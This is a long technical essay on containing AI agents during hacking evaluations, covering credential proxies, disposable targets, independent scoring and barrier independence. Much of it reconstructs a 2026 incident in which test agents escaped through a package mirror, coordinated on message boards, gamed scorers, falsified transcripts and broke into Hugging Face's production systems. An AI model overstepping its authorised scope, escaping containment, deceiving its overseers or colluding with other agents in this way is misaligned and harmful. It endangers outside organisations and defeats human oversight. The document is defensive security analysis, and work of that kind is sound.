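The keys still have to be stored somewhere, and a proxy is easier to defend than a sandbox. The proxy runs a fixed program that its operators chose, whereas a sandbox runs whatever the agent writes. Few people need access to the proxy. After a break-in, a team can also replace all its keys in one place, without searching through old containers and laptops.

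The danger from a proxy also depends on how many secrets it holds and where it runs. In Hawk, each run's egress proxy holds only the secrets for that run's rules. On installations that use Amazon's Nitro microVMs, these proxies run on machines that host no sandboxes. On those that use gVisor, a proxy may share a machine with other evaluations' sandboxes, so an agent that escaped from its sandbox could read the secrets of any proxy on that machine. Even on Nitro, anyone who takes over a machine hosting sandboxes can send requests through the proxies of the runs on it, which lets them use the secrets as the rules allow but not read them. The secrets are also in the controller, where task code runs.

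A proxy also needs protection from its administrators. Middleman's administrators can change where it forwards requests for a model. To stop an administrator, or someone with an administrator's stolen token, from sending a key to their own server, a separate list fixes which hosts may receive each key, and Middleman checks the list before every request. METR advises reviewing changes to that list as carefully as the addition of a new administrator.

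A proxy's protection also depends on what happens when it fails. By default, Hermes refuses to start a container if its proxy should be running but isn't. If the user turns this check off, Hermes puts the real keys in the container instead, so a proxy crash removes the protection. Silverlock requires the shared parts of an access system to "fail closed", meaning they refuse any request they cannot check. The evaluation then stops, but the keys stay out of the sandbox.

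### Other people's keys

A team can keep its own credentials from an agent but cannot control the keys that strangers leave in public. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* puts the number of keys exposed online in the tens of thousands. Many have no expiry date, so they work until their owners replace them. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude got into real organisations' systems with basic methods that Anthropic could not have blocked by securing its own keys. SecurityBrief lists exposed credentials among these methods, along with weak passwords and services that required no login.

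An agent that finds such a key can do whatever the key permits at any service the agent can reach. A credential proxy may not prevent this. Hawk's proxy replaces the `Authorization` header when it adds its own secret, but METR notes that a key sent in another header or in the address still reaches the service. The proxy's rules restrict which paths the agent can request, but not which account it uses. If the team lets its agent read public code on a hosting site, the agent could find a stranger's key there and use it to read that person's private files on the same site, if the rules allow those paths.

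Closing the network is therefore the main defence against this. If the web-shop agent can reach only its target and an offline package collection, it is unlikely to come across a stranger's key and has nowhere to use one. A test that needs the internet should permit as few hosts and paths as possible. The team can also search the proxy's log and the transcripts for strings that look like keys and tell the owners about any it finds, since only the owner or the service that issued a key can revoke it.

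## What a vulnerable test machine may be allowed to hold

A credential proxy protects the keys behind it, but not a key left on the target. The design rule is to assume that the agent will gain full control of the target, and to put nothing on it whose destruction, copying or misuse would matter outside the run. In the notation of the reachability rule, P(target) may contain only actions whose effects stay within the run.

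A team can check a target by imagining that, during the run, a stranger publishes everything on it and takes over every account the target can log in to. If the team would then have to change a password, warn a customer or pay a bill, the target holds something it shouldn't. In the web-shop evaluation, the stranger would get the flag, made-up customer records and a made-up administrator's password, and the team would at most have to repeat the run.

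### Six requirements

The first three requirements remove the machine's identity, its stored secrets and the trust that other machines place in it, because an intruder can use all three.

The target should have no cloud role, which is a set of permissions that a cloud provider attaches to a machine. A web server can serve pages without one. Some providers give new machines a default identity, so the team may have to remove the role.

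A vulnerable test machine should hold no live secrets. The team should build it from a clean image with newly generated passwords. Copying a working machine and deleting whatever looks sensitive is less reliable, because deleted files can survive in a disk's unused space, in the history of a code repository or in an earlier layer of a container image.

No machine outside the run should trust the target. For example, none should accept the target's login keys or certificates, or open a database to every connection from its address.

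The other three requirements limit the damage when somebody gets one of the earlier ones wrong. The target should have its own account or project at the cloud provider, with nothing else in it, so that a role attached by mistake doesn't give access to anything valuable. Each run should start with a fresh copy, because an earlier agent may have broken the target, left a way in or written down the answer. The team should destroy the target after the run, including its disks, saved copies and login keys. An automatic expiry date is safer than relying on someone to remember. If investigators may need evidence, the team has to copy the logs elsewhere before the target is destroyed.

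### What people leave on training machines

E.V.A. Information Security's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2025) shows how often real machines break these requirements. The firm searched the internet for ten widely used training applications, which are deliberately vulnerable programs for practising attacks. It confirmed 1,926 live copies on 1,626 servers and tested the 974 that ran on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It obtained 94 sets of cloud credentials, about one for every ten servers tested. Many allowed far more than a training application needs, and some gave administrator access to the whole cloud account. In several cases the firm also found working access tokens, private source code or real users' data.

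Some of the machines belonged to security companies. One linked to Palo Alto Networks gave full control of a cloud account. Another, linked to Cloudflare, used a default identity in Google's cloud that could read more than 300 storage buckets. The identity would have had nothing to read if the project had contained only that machine.

Pentera, which sells security testing, released *When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2026), a second publication of the same research. The announcement, carried by TMCnet (2026), also reports signs of intruders, including cryptocurrency mining, in about 20 per cent of the exposed environments.

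The research covered only machines that their owners had left open to the internet, so it probably overstates how careless people are with test machines in general. The 20 per cent figure is also of little use for judging agent evaluations, where the team invites the break-in. The findings about credentials are more relevant, because they show what an invited attacker might obtain. The individual cases are better supported than the percentages, since E.V.A. reports that the affected companies confirmed them.

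E.V.A. found that engineers often set up these applications for a demonstration without telling their security team, then forgot about them. Nobody was likely to check the permissions of a forgotten machine, which is a good reason to give every target an expiry date.

### Text and data that come back from the target

The target can also affect the agent. Tools on the attack machine pass the target's replies to the model, so hostile text on the target may work as a prompt injection. In a closed test, the team writes most of the target's text itself, but hostile text can still arrive in a copied code repository or a public container image, or an earlier agent can leave it behind.

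In AISI's July 2026 incident, one agent tried to plant malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and execute them. An agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. A target shared between runs would give agents another place to leave instructions for each other.

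A specially prepared reply might exploit a flaw in a scanner or web browser to run code on the attack machine. Whoever wrote the reply would then have access to everything that machine holds, so the rule for the target must also apply to the attack machine. A researcher's laptop with saved logins, for example, is a bad machine to attack from.

Even harmless text can lead an agent to target the wrong people. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that a term in the DNS records of AISI's test network also appeared in a real developer's public email address. The agent concluded from coincidences like this that two unrelated developers and their projects were part of the exercise. Anthropic's fictional company created a similar risk because it shared its name with a real domain. Teams can avoid part of the problem by using domain names that nobody can register. Internet standards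 reserve the ending `.test` for testing, so `shop.test` cannot become a stranger's website. Teams still need to search for invented names of people, products and companies before using them.

The target may also reveal who is running the test. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators, and when it had done some of its research. Machine names, user names and build records can contain such clues. An agent willing to deceive people could use an operator's name to do so, so the team should replace these details with neutral ones.

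### Keeping the score independent of the target

If the agent controls the target, it also controls any part of the scoring system on that machine, so the score no longer measures the skill the team wanted to test.

| Item | What the agent could do if it controlled the item | Where the item belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The correct flag used for grading | Make its own answer the correct one | With the controller |
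| The scorer | Report success whatever happened | With the controller or in a separate container |
| The reference solution | Copy a route instead of finding one | Out of reach until the run ends |
| The supply of target images | Start the next run with a target that is already open | In a store that no run can write to |

Inspect Cyber, AISI's extension of Inspect for hacking tests, separates the first item from the target. AISI's *Evaluation Configuration* describes two files. One lists the machines, with the agent's environment named `default` and the vulnerable server named `victim`. The other describes the test, and for the web shop it could look like this:

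```yaml
name: web_shop
sandbox:
  type: docker
  config: compose.yaml
files:
  "victim:/root/flag.txt": flag.txt
flag: "a-long-random-string"
variants:
  basic:
    prompt: Break into the shop and report the flag.
```

Inspect creates both environments and copies `flag.txt` to the server. The agent works from `default` and submits a string, which Inspect compares with the `flag` value in its own configuration. An agent that takes over the server can read, change or delete `flag.txt`, but only reading it helps the agent pass, because Inspect doesn't use that copy for grading.

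The `victim:` prefix is easy to leave out, and without it Inspect copies the flag to the agent's own environment, where the agent can read it without attacking anything. The optional setup script also runs in the agent's environment, so it must not leave secrets there. AISI's short example of the machine file sets no network rules, so a team that starts from it has to add an internal network.

This configuration uses the same flag in every run. If an agent passes the flag to another run, the agent in that run can submit it without breaking in. A team can prevent this by generating a random flag for each run, placing one copy on the server and keeping the other with the controller.

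Separate scoring stops an agent from rewriting the result, but a correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it, as in the o1-preview case. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so someone still has to read the transcripts.

Some tasks have no flag. If the agent must repair the shop's vulnerability without breaking the shop, for example, the scorer has to try the old attack and place an order. The agent can edit these checks if they run on the server, so the team can keep them in another container and start it only after the agent has finished. If the container has to exist during the run, the team can give it no network connection and relay its messages through the controller. METR mentions this kind of trusted relay as a way to build controlled channels between isolated containers and the agent.

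If the instructions for building the server's image copy the whole task folder, the reference solution may end up on the target along with the shop's code. Listing each file to copy avoids this.

The image itself needs protection because it determines what the next run will contain. Image names usually include a tag such as `victim:1.0.0`, and anyone who can write to the image store can often point that tag at a different image. In 2026, agents at OpenAI tried to substitute a target's image. AISI explains that a team can identify an image by its digest instead of a tag. The digest is a fingerprint calculated from the image's contents, so a changed image has a different digest and cannot replace the original. The digest doesn't show that the original was safe, and the team has to update it for each new version of the image. The agent must also have no access to the file that contains the digest.

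### A company network whose machines trust one another

An intruder in a real company moves from machine to machine by exploiting the trust between them, which a test with one isolated server cannot measure. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes AISI's move from public hacking challenges to custom cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with various operating systems, realistic connections and defensive software.

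The rule still works if the team treats the whole range as the target. Machines inside the range can trust one another as much as the exercise requires, as long as no machine outside trusts any of them. The range has its own login service, certificate authority and made-up staff with generated passwords. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the whole network, because an agent could have left an account or a program on any machine in an earlier run.

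Administrative software is the easiest way to break this boundary by accident. A company may automatically install backup or monitoring software on every new machine and connect it to a central server that also controls real machines. The range's machines should not have this software, and any defensive tools the exercise needs should report to a server inside the range.

The sandbox can also make the network unrealistic. In some of Hawk's strict settings, containers have no network card and can communicate only over TCP, the protocol that web pages and remote logins commonly use. METR notes that a connection to a port where no program is listening is first accepted and then reset. An agent that scans the network would therefore detect services that do not exist. METR's solution is to put tasks that need a port scan in a separate evaluation, where the sandbox keeps its network card.

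The team must also check what access the agent starts with. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted route in. According to AISI's summary, the two new OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. However, a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

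Such an error can change what a score means even if nothing outside the range is at risk. The score shows what the models could do from the easier starting position, not how often they would have succeeded from the intended one. If all three models had the same extra access, the comparison between them still holds. Before the first run, a team can look for these errors by running a script from the agent's starting point, listing every machine and account the script can use, and comparing the list with the plan.

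Zero Energy also shows why testers should not relax the rule for difficult targets. A team that had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol might have concluded that no agent would take over the network, and might then have left something valuable on it.

### A test of stealing cloud credentials

If a test requires the agent to break into the web shop, obtain the server's temporary cloud credentials and use them to read a file, the target must have the cloud role that the first requirement forbids.

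One solution is to simulate the cloud with imitation metadata and storage services inside the run. The imitation metadata service issues credentials that only the imitation storage service accepts. Hawk blocks the real metadata address for every sandbox, so a test there would need an imitation metadata service. However, an imitation may respond differently from the real service, which could confuse an agent's tools or show the agent that the cloud is fake.

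If the test needs a real cloud, the team can use a disposable account:

1. Create an account that no other account trusts, and put the flag in its only storage bucket.
2. Give the server a role that can read this bucket and do nothing else. Set the same limit on the whole account, so that a mistake in the role cannot widen it.
3. Send the agent's cloud traffic through a private connection that accepts requests only for this account.
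4. After the run, revoke the credentials, delete the bucket and close the account.

The account-wide limit matters because even in an empty account, someone who can rent machines can run up a bill or use the machines to attack strangers. If the exercise involves renting machines, the team has to cap how many can be rented and restrict their network access.

Worthless credentials can also serve as an alarm. No legitimate program outside the run uses them, so a request that uses them from an address outside the run means they have leaked. The team should check for such requests until the credentials stop working.

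### A target that needs the internet

A web shop might send each card to an outside payment company for approval. If the server can reach the internet, so can an agent that controls it. The team can't make this connection worthless as it can a password, because an agent could use the connection to harm other people. The team has to replace the outside service or restrict the connection.

Malware researchers faced this problem long before AI agents. Many malicious programs do nothing until a server on the internet sends them instructions, but with an open connection they also send spam and attack people. In *GQ*, Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) describe a system they had developed and operated for six years to run such programs. A gateway separated the infected machines from the internet and from the network the researchers used to manage them. A separate server decided how to handle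 each connection. It could block, slow, redirect or rewrite the traffic, and have an infected machine restored to a clean copy.

The researchers worked out the rules for each program in stages. They first blocked all outside contact and redirected the program's traffic to a *sink server*, which accepts any traffic without giving a meaningful reply. They studied what the program had tried to send and allowed only the traffic they believed was safe, using rules as narrow as possible. They then repeated the process with another run of the program. One activity report shows that the gateway let 682 connections through to a spam program's command server and redirected 144,997 attempts to send mail.

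Two of the researchers' cases show why the default should be to block. In 2008 they ran programs from Storm, a network of infected computers. Many articles had described these programs as harmless relays. The researchers allowed only the traffic that carried instructions, and their sink server then received attempts to log in to strangers' file servers and insert malicious code into web pages. A looser policy would have let these attempts through. In 2009, another spam program stopped working when it did not receive the greeting that Google's mail server normally sends, so the researchers let it send a single test message to Google. Google recognised the program's own greeting and reported the address, and a public blocklist added the researchers' machines. The researchers had thought the message was harmless, but afterwards they stopped allowing even test messages.

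The web-shop team can use the same method. It runs the shop with a sink server, sees that the shop contacts one payment address, and puts an imitation payment service there. It permits the real address only if no imitation works, and then only through a proxy that the shop does not control. An imitation also makes scores easier to compare. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti point out in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* that the same experiment may give different results because outside servers influence how malware behaves and can change between runs.

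GQ's record does not show that its methods would contain an AI agent. Kreibich and colleagues assumed that malware could not break out of its virtual machine, and they had no way to verify that their rules worked as intended. Some malware stops if it detects a virtual machine, so the researchers ran some programs on physical computers, which took about six minutes to restore. An agent can investigate an imitation service much more flexibly than malware can, and it may try a different approach when one fails.

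Researchers also disagreed about whether malware could run safely with a live connection. The team behind Botlab, a similar system, stopped analysing new programs because even a harmless-looking message might cause other infected computers to send harmful traffic. Kreibich and colleagues accepted that a program might not work under tight restrictions, but said that in their experience such restrictions could still guarantee that it harmed nobody else. Either way, a team that cannot connect its target safely has to give up some realism or drop the task. Since its July 2026 incident, AISI has been building finer network controls into its ranges, and its staff must now justify any decision to grant internet access.

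## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment through OpenAI's package mirror and broke into production systems at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to do so, but they were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives times for most of the steps, so readers can work out at each one what the agents shared and which barrier held.

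### The environment before the incident

OpenAI ran each agent's commands in a separate container inside a virtual machine and set the network rules separately from the containers. In the tests that led to the break-in, agents had no direct internet access. They installed software from a package mirror, JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted. The mirror was connected to the internet to download packages. On some other tasks, agents could also read web pages through a web cache with centrally enforced rules.

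Many runs used the same mirror with the same credential, which let them write files as well as download packages.

The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task names a vulnerability in a program, and the agent has to use it to obtain a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products to measure the models' full ability. For 198 of the tasks, no OpenAI model had ever found a solution, and some of these tasks probably have none. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended vulnerability.

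### Messages in May, administrator access in June

The trouble began in training, also with tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May, an agent needed files from Google Drive to fill in a spreadsheet but could not reach them. It tried to get the mirror to fetch them, which failed but left a file in the mirror. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing database file left a note in the mirror asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began adding their own. The shared credential allowed agents to write to the mirror, so no barrier had failed.

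On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the mirror to make it contact outside addresses for them. Their containers still had no direct internet connection, but the mirror no longer kept the test environment separate from the internet. OpenAI says the agents relied partly on information from the message board in the shared storage.

Agents with access to the web cache also misused it that day. They found six Hugging Face users' tokens exposed online, used them to create a repository on the platform, and set up a relay there to reach other websites. OpenAI has found no connection between this activity and the July break-in, but the activity shows that the web cache, like the mirror, was a supporting service with an indirect route out.

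On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation found another flaw in the mirror, which let them turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. Within days they could run their own code on the mirror. Under the reachability rule, the agents' authority now included everything the mirror could do. Responders traced an alert to the evaluation on 27 June but let the evaluation continue.

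### The repairs of 5 and 6 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic made the mirror unavailable. Responders investigating the outage the next day found an administrator-level compromise, including an unauthorised user account. They took the mirror offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then built a new copy, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

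These repairs fixed the known flaws, but all the runs still shared one mirror, which still had an internet connection. The mirror also accepted some requests from anyone on its network without requiring a credential. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new mirror failed. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than two days after the new mirror came online, an agent succeeded.

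Later that day, agents rebuilt the message board by creating folders in the mirror and using the folder names as messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that they did this without logging in. Removing the shared credential took away one source of authority, but the agents still had ambient authority from their place on the network. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues.

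In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) counts eight vulnerabilities that JFrog credited to OpenAI in its later release notes, which gives an idea of how many flaws the mirror had. Even if the responders had repaired every flaw they knew about in early July, the agents might still have had a way out.

### 9 July: out of the container, stopped, and out through the mirror

On 9 July, an agent gained administrator control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. Later that night, a second agent independently gained the same control. It then tried to connect to the internet from the virtual machine, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent instead reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the mirror.

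Three parts of the design had different results:

| Part | What it had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Keep the agent away from the surrounding virtual machine | It failed, twice |
| Outbound network controls | Stop the virtual machine from connecting to the internet | They held |
| Package mirror | Supply packages without giving agents its internet connection | It failed |

The escape from the container did not give the agent internet access, although it looks like the most serious failure. Nor was it necessary for that access, because other agents had already reached the internet through the mirror the day before. As OpenAI intended, the outbound controls blocked the agent's direct connection and let it contact the mirror, but they did not stop the mirror from making the outside connection.

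The escapes threatened the evaluation's records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to leave their containers and replace part of the system that ran their commands, so the transcript could show one command while a different one ran. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests of the method.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries unless OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after the system wrote it, since an unaltered log can still contain false output. Wijk and colleagues also found no successful change of that kind.

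Also on 9 July, agents took over a machine outside OpenAI. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put a test environment for a related benchmark online without requiring a login. Agents exploited this to gain administrator access inside the customer's container. Modal says its own isolation held. The agents now had a machine with ordinary internet access, where they could run programs that OpenAI's network rules did not cover. They could send it instructions through the mirror.

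### Hugging Face, 10 to 13 July

Agents suspected that Hugging Face stored material about their tests. On 10 July, one of them found credentials belonging to 14 users in a public dataset on the platform, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them on the message board. OpenAI did not own these credentials, so it could have kept the agents from getting them only by keeping the agents off the internet.

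The credentials let the agents act as ordinary users, who can upload datasets. Hugging Face's servers open these datasets to show previews. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a server return some of its own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. About eleven and a half hours later, agents used a different flaw to run a command on one of these servers. Both times, the barrier between a user's data and the machine that processes it failed.

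The agents ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets, and gained administrator control of at least one machine hosting them. In under 13 hours, they went from one worker to administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters. One stolen secret for a cluster-access tool let them list about 54 destinations. They also took a key to the company's private network, connected the machine at Modal to that network, and downloaded four private code repositories.

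Some of Hugging Face's barriers held. One agent obtained temporary credentials from a worker but could use them only to read details of that machine and its workload, and the cluster refused its requests for broader access. Another agent changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change, which never reached production. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company found its published software clean.

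The credential for the private network, for example, gave access to too much. Tailscale, which makes the network software, suggests having machines prove their identity instead of using a stored key. It also recommends traffic logs and safer default settings. Even with these changes, an agent that controlled an approved machine might have been able to use that machine's connection.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the remaining agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is available to the public.

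Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, without knowing whose model was responsible. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. Commercial AI models refused its requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it ran a model on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

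OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this discovery as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

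### OpenAI's own systems, 19 July

The escalation inside OpenAI on 19 July was separate from the Hugging Face break-in, although both began with OpenAI's evaluations and involved the same mirror. OpenAI says the activity against its own infrastructure was not part of the events that led to the break-in and did not contribute to them. The dates support this for the 19 July escalation, since Hugging Face had cut off the agents six days earlier.

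The earlier activity did help the later agents. On 13 July, agents had run code on the rebuilt mirror and stolen the key it used to sign administrator credentials. They left the key material in mirror storage that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found it, decrypted the key and made themselves administrators again. They did not have to repeat the attack because the mirror had kept the results between sets of runs.

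That day, agents also used a publicly known kernel flaw to get from one of the mirror's containers to the machine running it. They gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store, including keys for the mirror and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents also created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud, which might have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

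The mirror ran on a cluster whose credentials gave access to OpenAI's wider research infrastructure, although it did not need that access to supply packages.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 about unusual use of the mirror's identities. Agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. The alert led OpenAI to discover the whole incident, but to protect the secrets, someone would have had to act on it within two hours and forty minutes.

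### Which changes would have blocked which steps

On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 areas of the mirror that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then moved research workloads into microVMs, initially with no outbound access, and removed the mirror from the environment. Its longer-term design has independent layers of network controls at the sandbox and the cluster.

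| Change | Steps it would have blocked | Steps it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| A microVM for each workload | Perhaps the container escapes of 9 July, and the falsified records that depended on escaping | Messages between runs, and internet access through the mirror |
| Two independent network layers | Internet access on 26 May and from 8 July, if the cluster layer also restricted the mirror | Messages between runs that could use the same permitted service |
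| Removal of the mirror | The message board, internet access through the mirror, the administrator access of 26 June and 13 July, and the mirror's part in the 19 July escalation | Misuse of the web cache, as on 26 May |
| Network settings that workloads cannot change | The public entry points of 19 July | The earlier escape and the reading of secrets |

OpenAI's most useful change was to remove the mirror, because the agents depended on it at almost every stage. MicroVMs alone would have helped less. An agent inside a perfect microVM could still have left messages in the mirror and used the mirror's internet connection. Putting the agents in microVMs would not have protected the mirror's host on 19 July either, because the kernel flaw was on that host. OpenAI now plans to isolate software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, which should cover services like the mirror.

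The two network layers help only if the outer one also covers supporting services. On 9 July, the existing controls blocked the agent's direct connection, and a second identical rule around the agent would only have blocked the same connection. A rule that let the mirror contact only its package registries would have blocked most of the other destinations. OpenAI rightly says that compromising one workload or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

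OpenAI still has a shared service with outside access. High-risk workloads may use a service that supplies cached internet content when a task needs it, and other research workloads can get permission to fetch live content. There are therefore fewer indirect routes, but some remain. The caching service could repeat the old problem if agents can write to it, affect what it stores or choose what it fetches.

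Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, which blocks the route used to enter on 11 July. It also tightened its rules on which containers its clusters accept. The stricter rules could have stopped agents from starting containers with control over their host on 12 July. The company also replaced the stolen credentials, but this only ends existing access.

If each cluster had used separate credentials, the agents could not have used a secret from one cluster to enter another. An agent that took over a worker could still have harmed that worker's cluster. Separate credentials would help much less if one access tool held all of them and accepted a single secret from any cluster.

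### Poor isolation, slow response or bad training

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, attributes the incident to a classic security design failure. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but had them all share a component with network access. Horatau points out that browser makers have long assumed that someone will break through their sandboxes, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage.

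OpenAI's main defence is that the flaws in the mirror were previously unknown. That explains why it could not fix them in advance, but not why one flaw in a package service was enough to reach the internet. The agents also did not need a flaw to set up the original message board. Poor isolation is the best explanation for how the agents got out, but it does not explain why hundreds of them attacked another company once they had internet access.

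The evidence that OpenAI responded slowly is almost as strong. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. The people who led the response to the July outage did not know what this meant. They found that agents had taken over the mirror, and evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

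A quicker response would have helped only if it had also been the right one, though. On 5 and 6 July, responders promptly made reasonable repairs to the flaws they knew about, but agents got round the repairs within two days. Stopping the evaluations or removing the mirror at that point would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors used in its investigation.

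The third diagnosis concerns the models. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. They found that agents given impossible tasks were mostly trying to trick the automatic scorer. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out the correct flags from public information. But they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flags, and they aimed to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

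OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack could not improve their scores.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part in it. Some agents refused, and some objected to particular actions, such as emailing a dataset's owner. One agent paused over whether to run code at Hugging Face, but went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" on the board. It described this message as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to grant it.

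Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced this behaviour, so the evidence for that comes from OpenAI. It found that agents probed their surroundings more often over the course of one of the research model's training runs, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication also increased. Some of this behaviour earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

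Difficulty and persistence made this worse. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger allowances for reasoning were also more likely to take part. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, without changes to the models themselves. Even a rare behaviour can still matter, however, when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

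The independent investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of why they did it. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read them. It made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of the agent in the transcript. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although the investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

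OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the mirror to exchange messages and reach the internet. Training rewarded some agents for using infrastructure in unintended ways, and the finished model did so again in July. The weak isolation therefore gave the agents a way out and probably also helped teach them to look for one. Isolation is as important during training as during the final test, even if the training tasks are unrelated to hacking.

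### Other disclosures in 2026

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in 2026 that their models had attacked real systems during testing. The technology news site The Decoder cites METR as saying that Anthropic has reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July incident to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents from more than one company therefore acted against outsiders, and the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in was not involved. The counts are a poor basis for comparing the models because they come from only ten runs, and one run could include several actions.

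These cases differ most in how the agents got internet access. OpenAI's agents broke through a supporting service, Anthropic's had a connection that nobody at the company knew about, and AISI's had permission. Better sandboxes would therefore have prevented only some of the harm.

METR reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed an incident that the company found later.

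## How many barriers are enough, and how to test them

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet despite a container, a virtual machine, outbound network controls and a restricted package mirror. The number of barriers is therefore a poor guide to how safe a layout is. It matters more whether the agent has to defeat all of them, and whether defeating one helps it defeat the next.

### Independence and common causes

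Two barriers are *independent* if one can fail without making the other easier to pass. Suppose the web-shop team puts three barriers between the attack machine and the internet: a firewall on the run's network, a proxy, and a second firewall on the cloud account. The team guesses that each has a 0.1 chance of failing against a determined agent. If the barriers are independent, the chance that all three fail together is:

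0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that one administrator credential can change the settings of all three, and that the agent has a 0.05 chance of getting it. The chance of failure becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

The shared credential makes an escape about 51 times as likely. Adding a fourth barrier that opens to the same credential would lower the probability of escape only from 0.0510 to 0.0501. Giving one of the three barriers its own credential would help much more. An agent with the shared credential would still have to get past that barrier, so the probability would fall to 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.006.

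Engineers call a weakness like the shared credential a *common cause of failure*. Two proxies that run the same software have a common cause, because one flaw lets an agent through both. So do two firewalls that take their rules from the same file, and a monitor that runs on the machine it monitors. To find common causes, a team can list everything each barrier depends on, including the people who can change it, and look for items listed under more than one barrier.

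After its incident, OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls, including some that prevent attacks, some that detect them and some that limit the damage. The two network layers in its new design follow this principle. Agents that can save their progress could get past the controls one at a time, so OpenAI is too optimistic when it argues that a group of agents would have to get past all of them simultaneously.

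### Why the figures mislead over many runs

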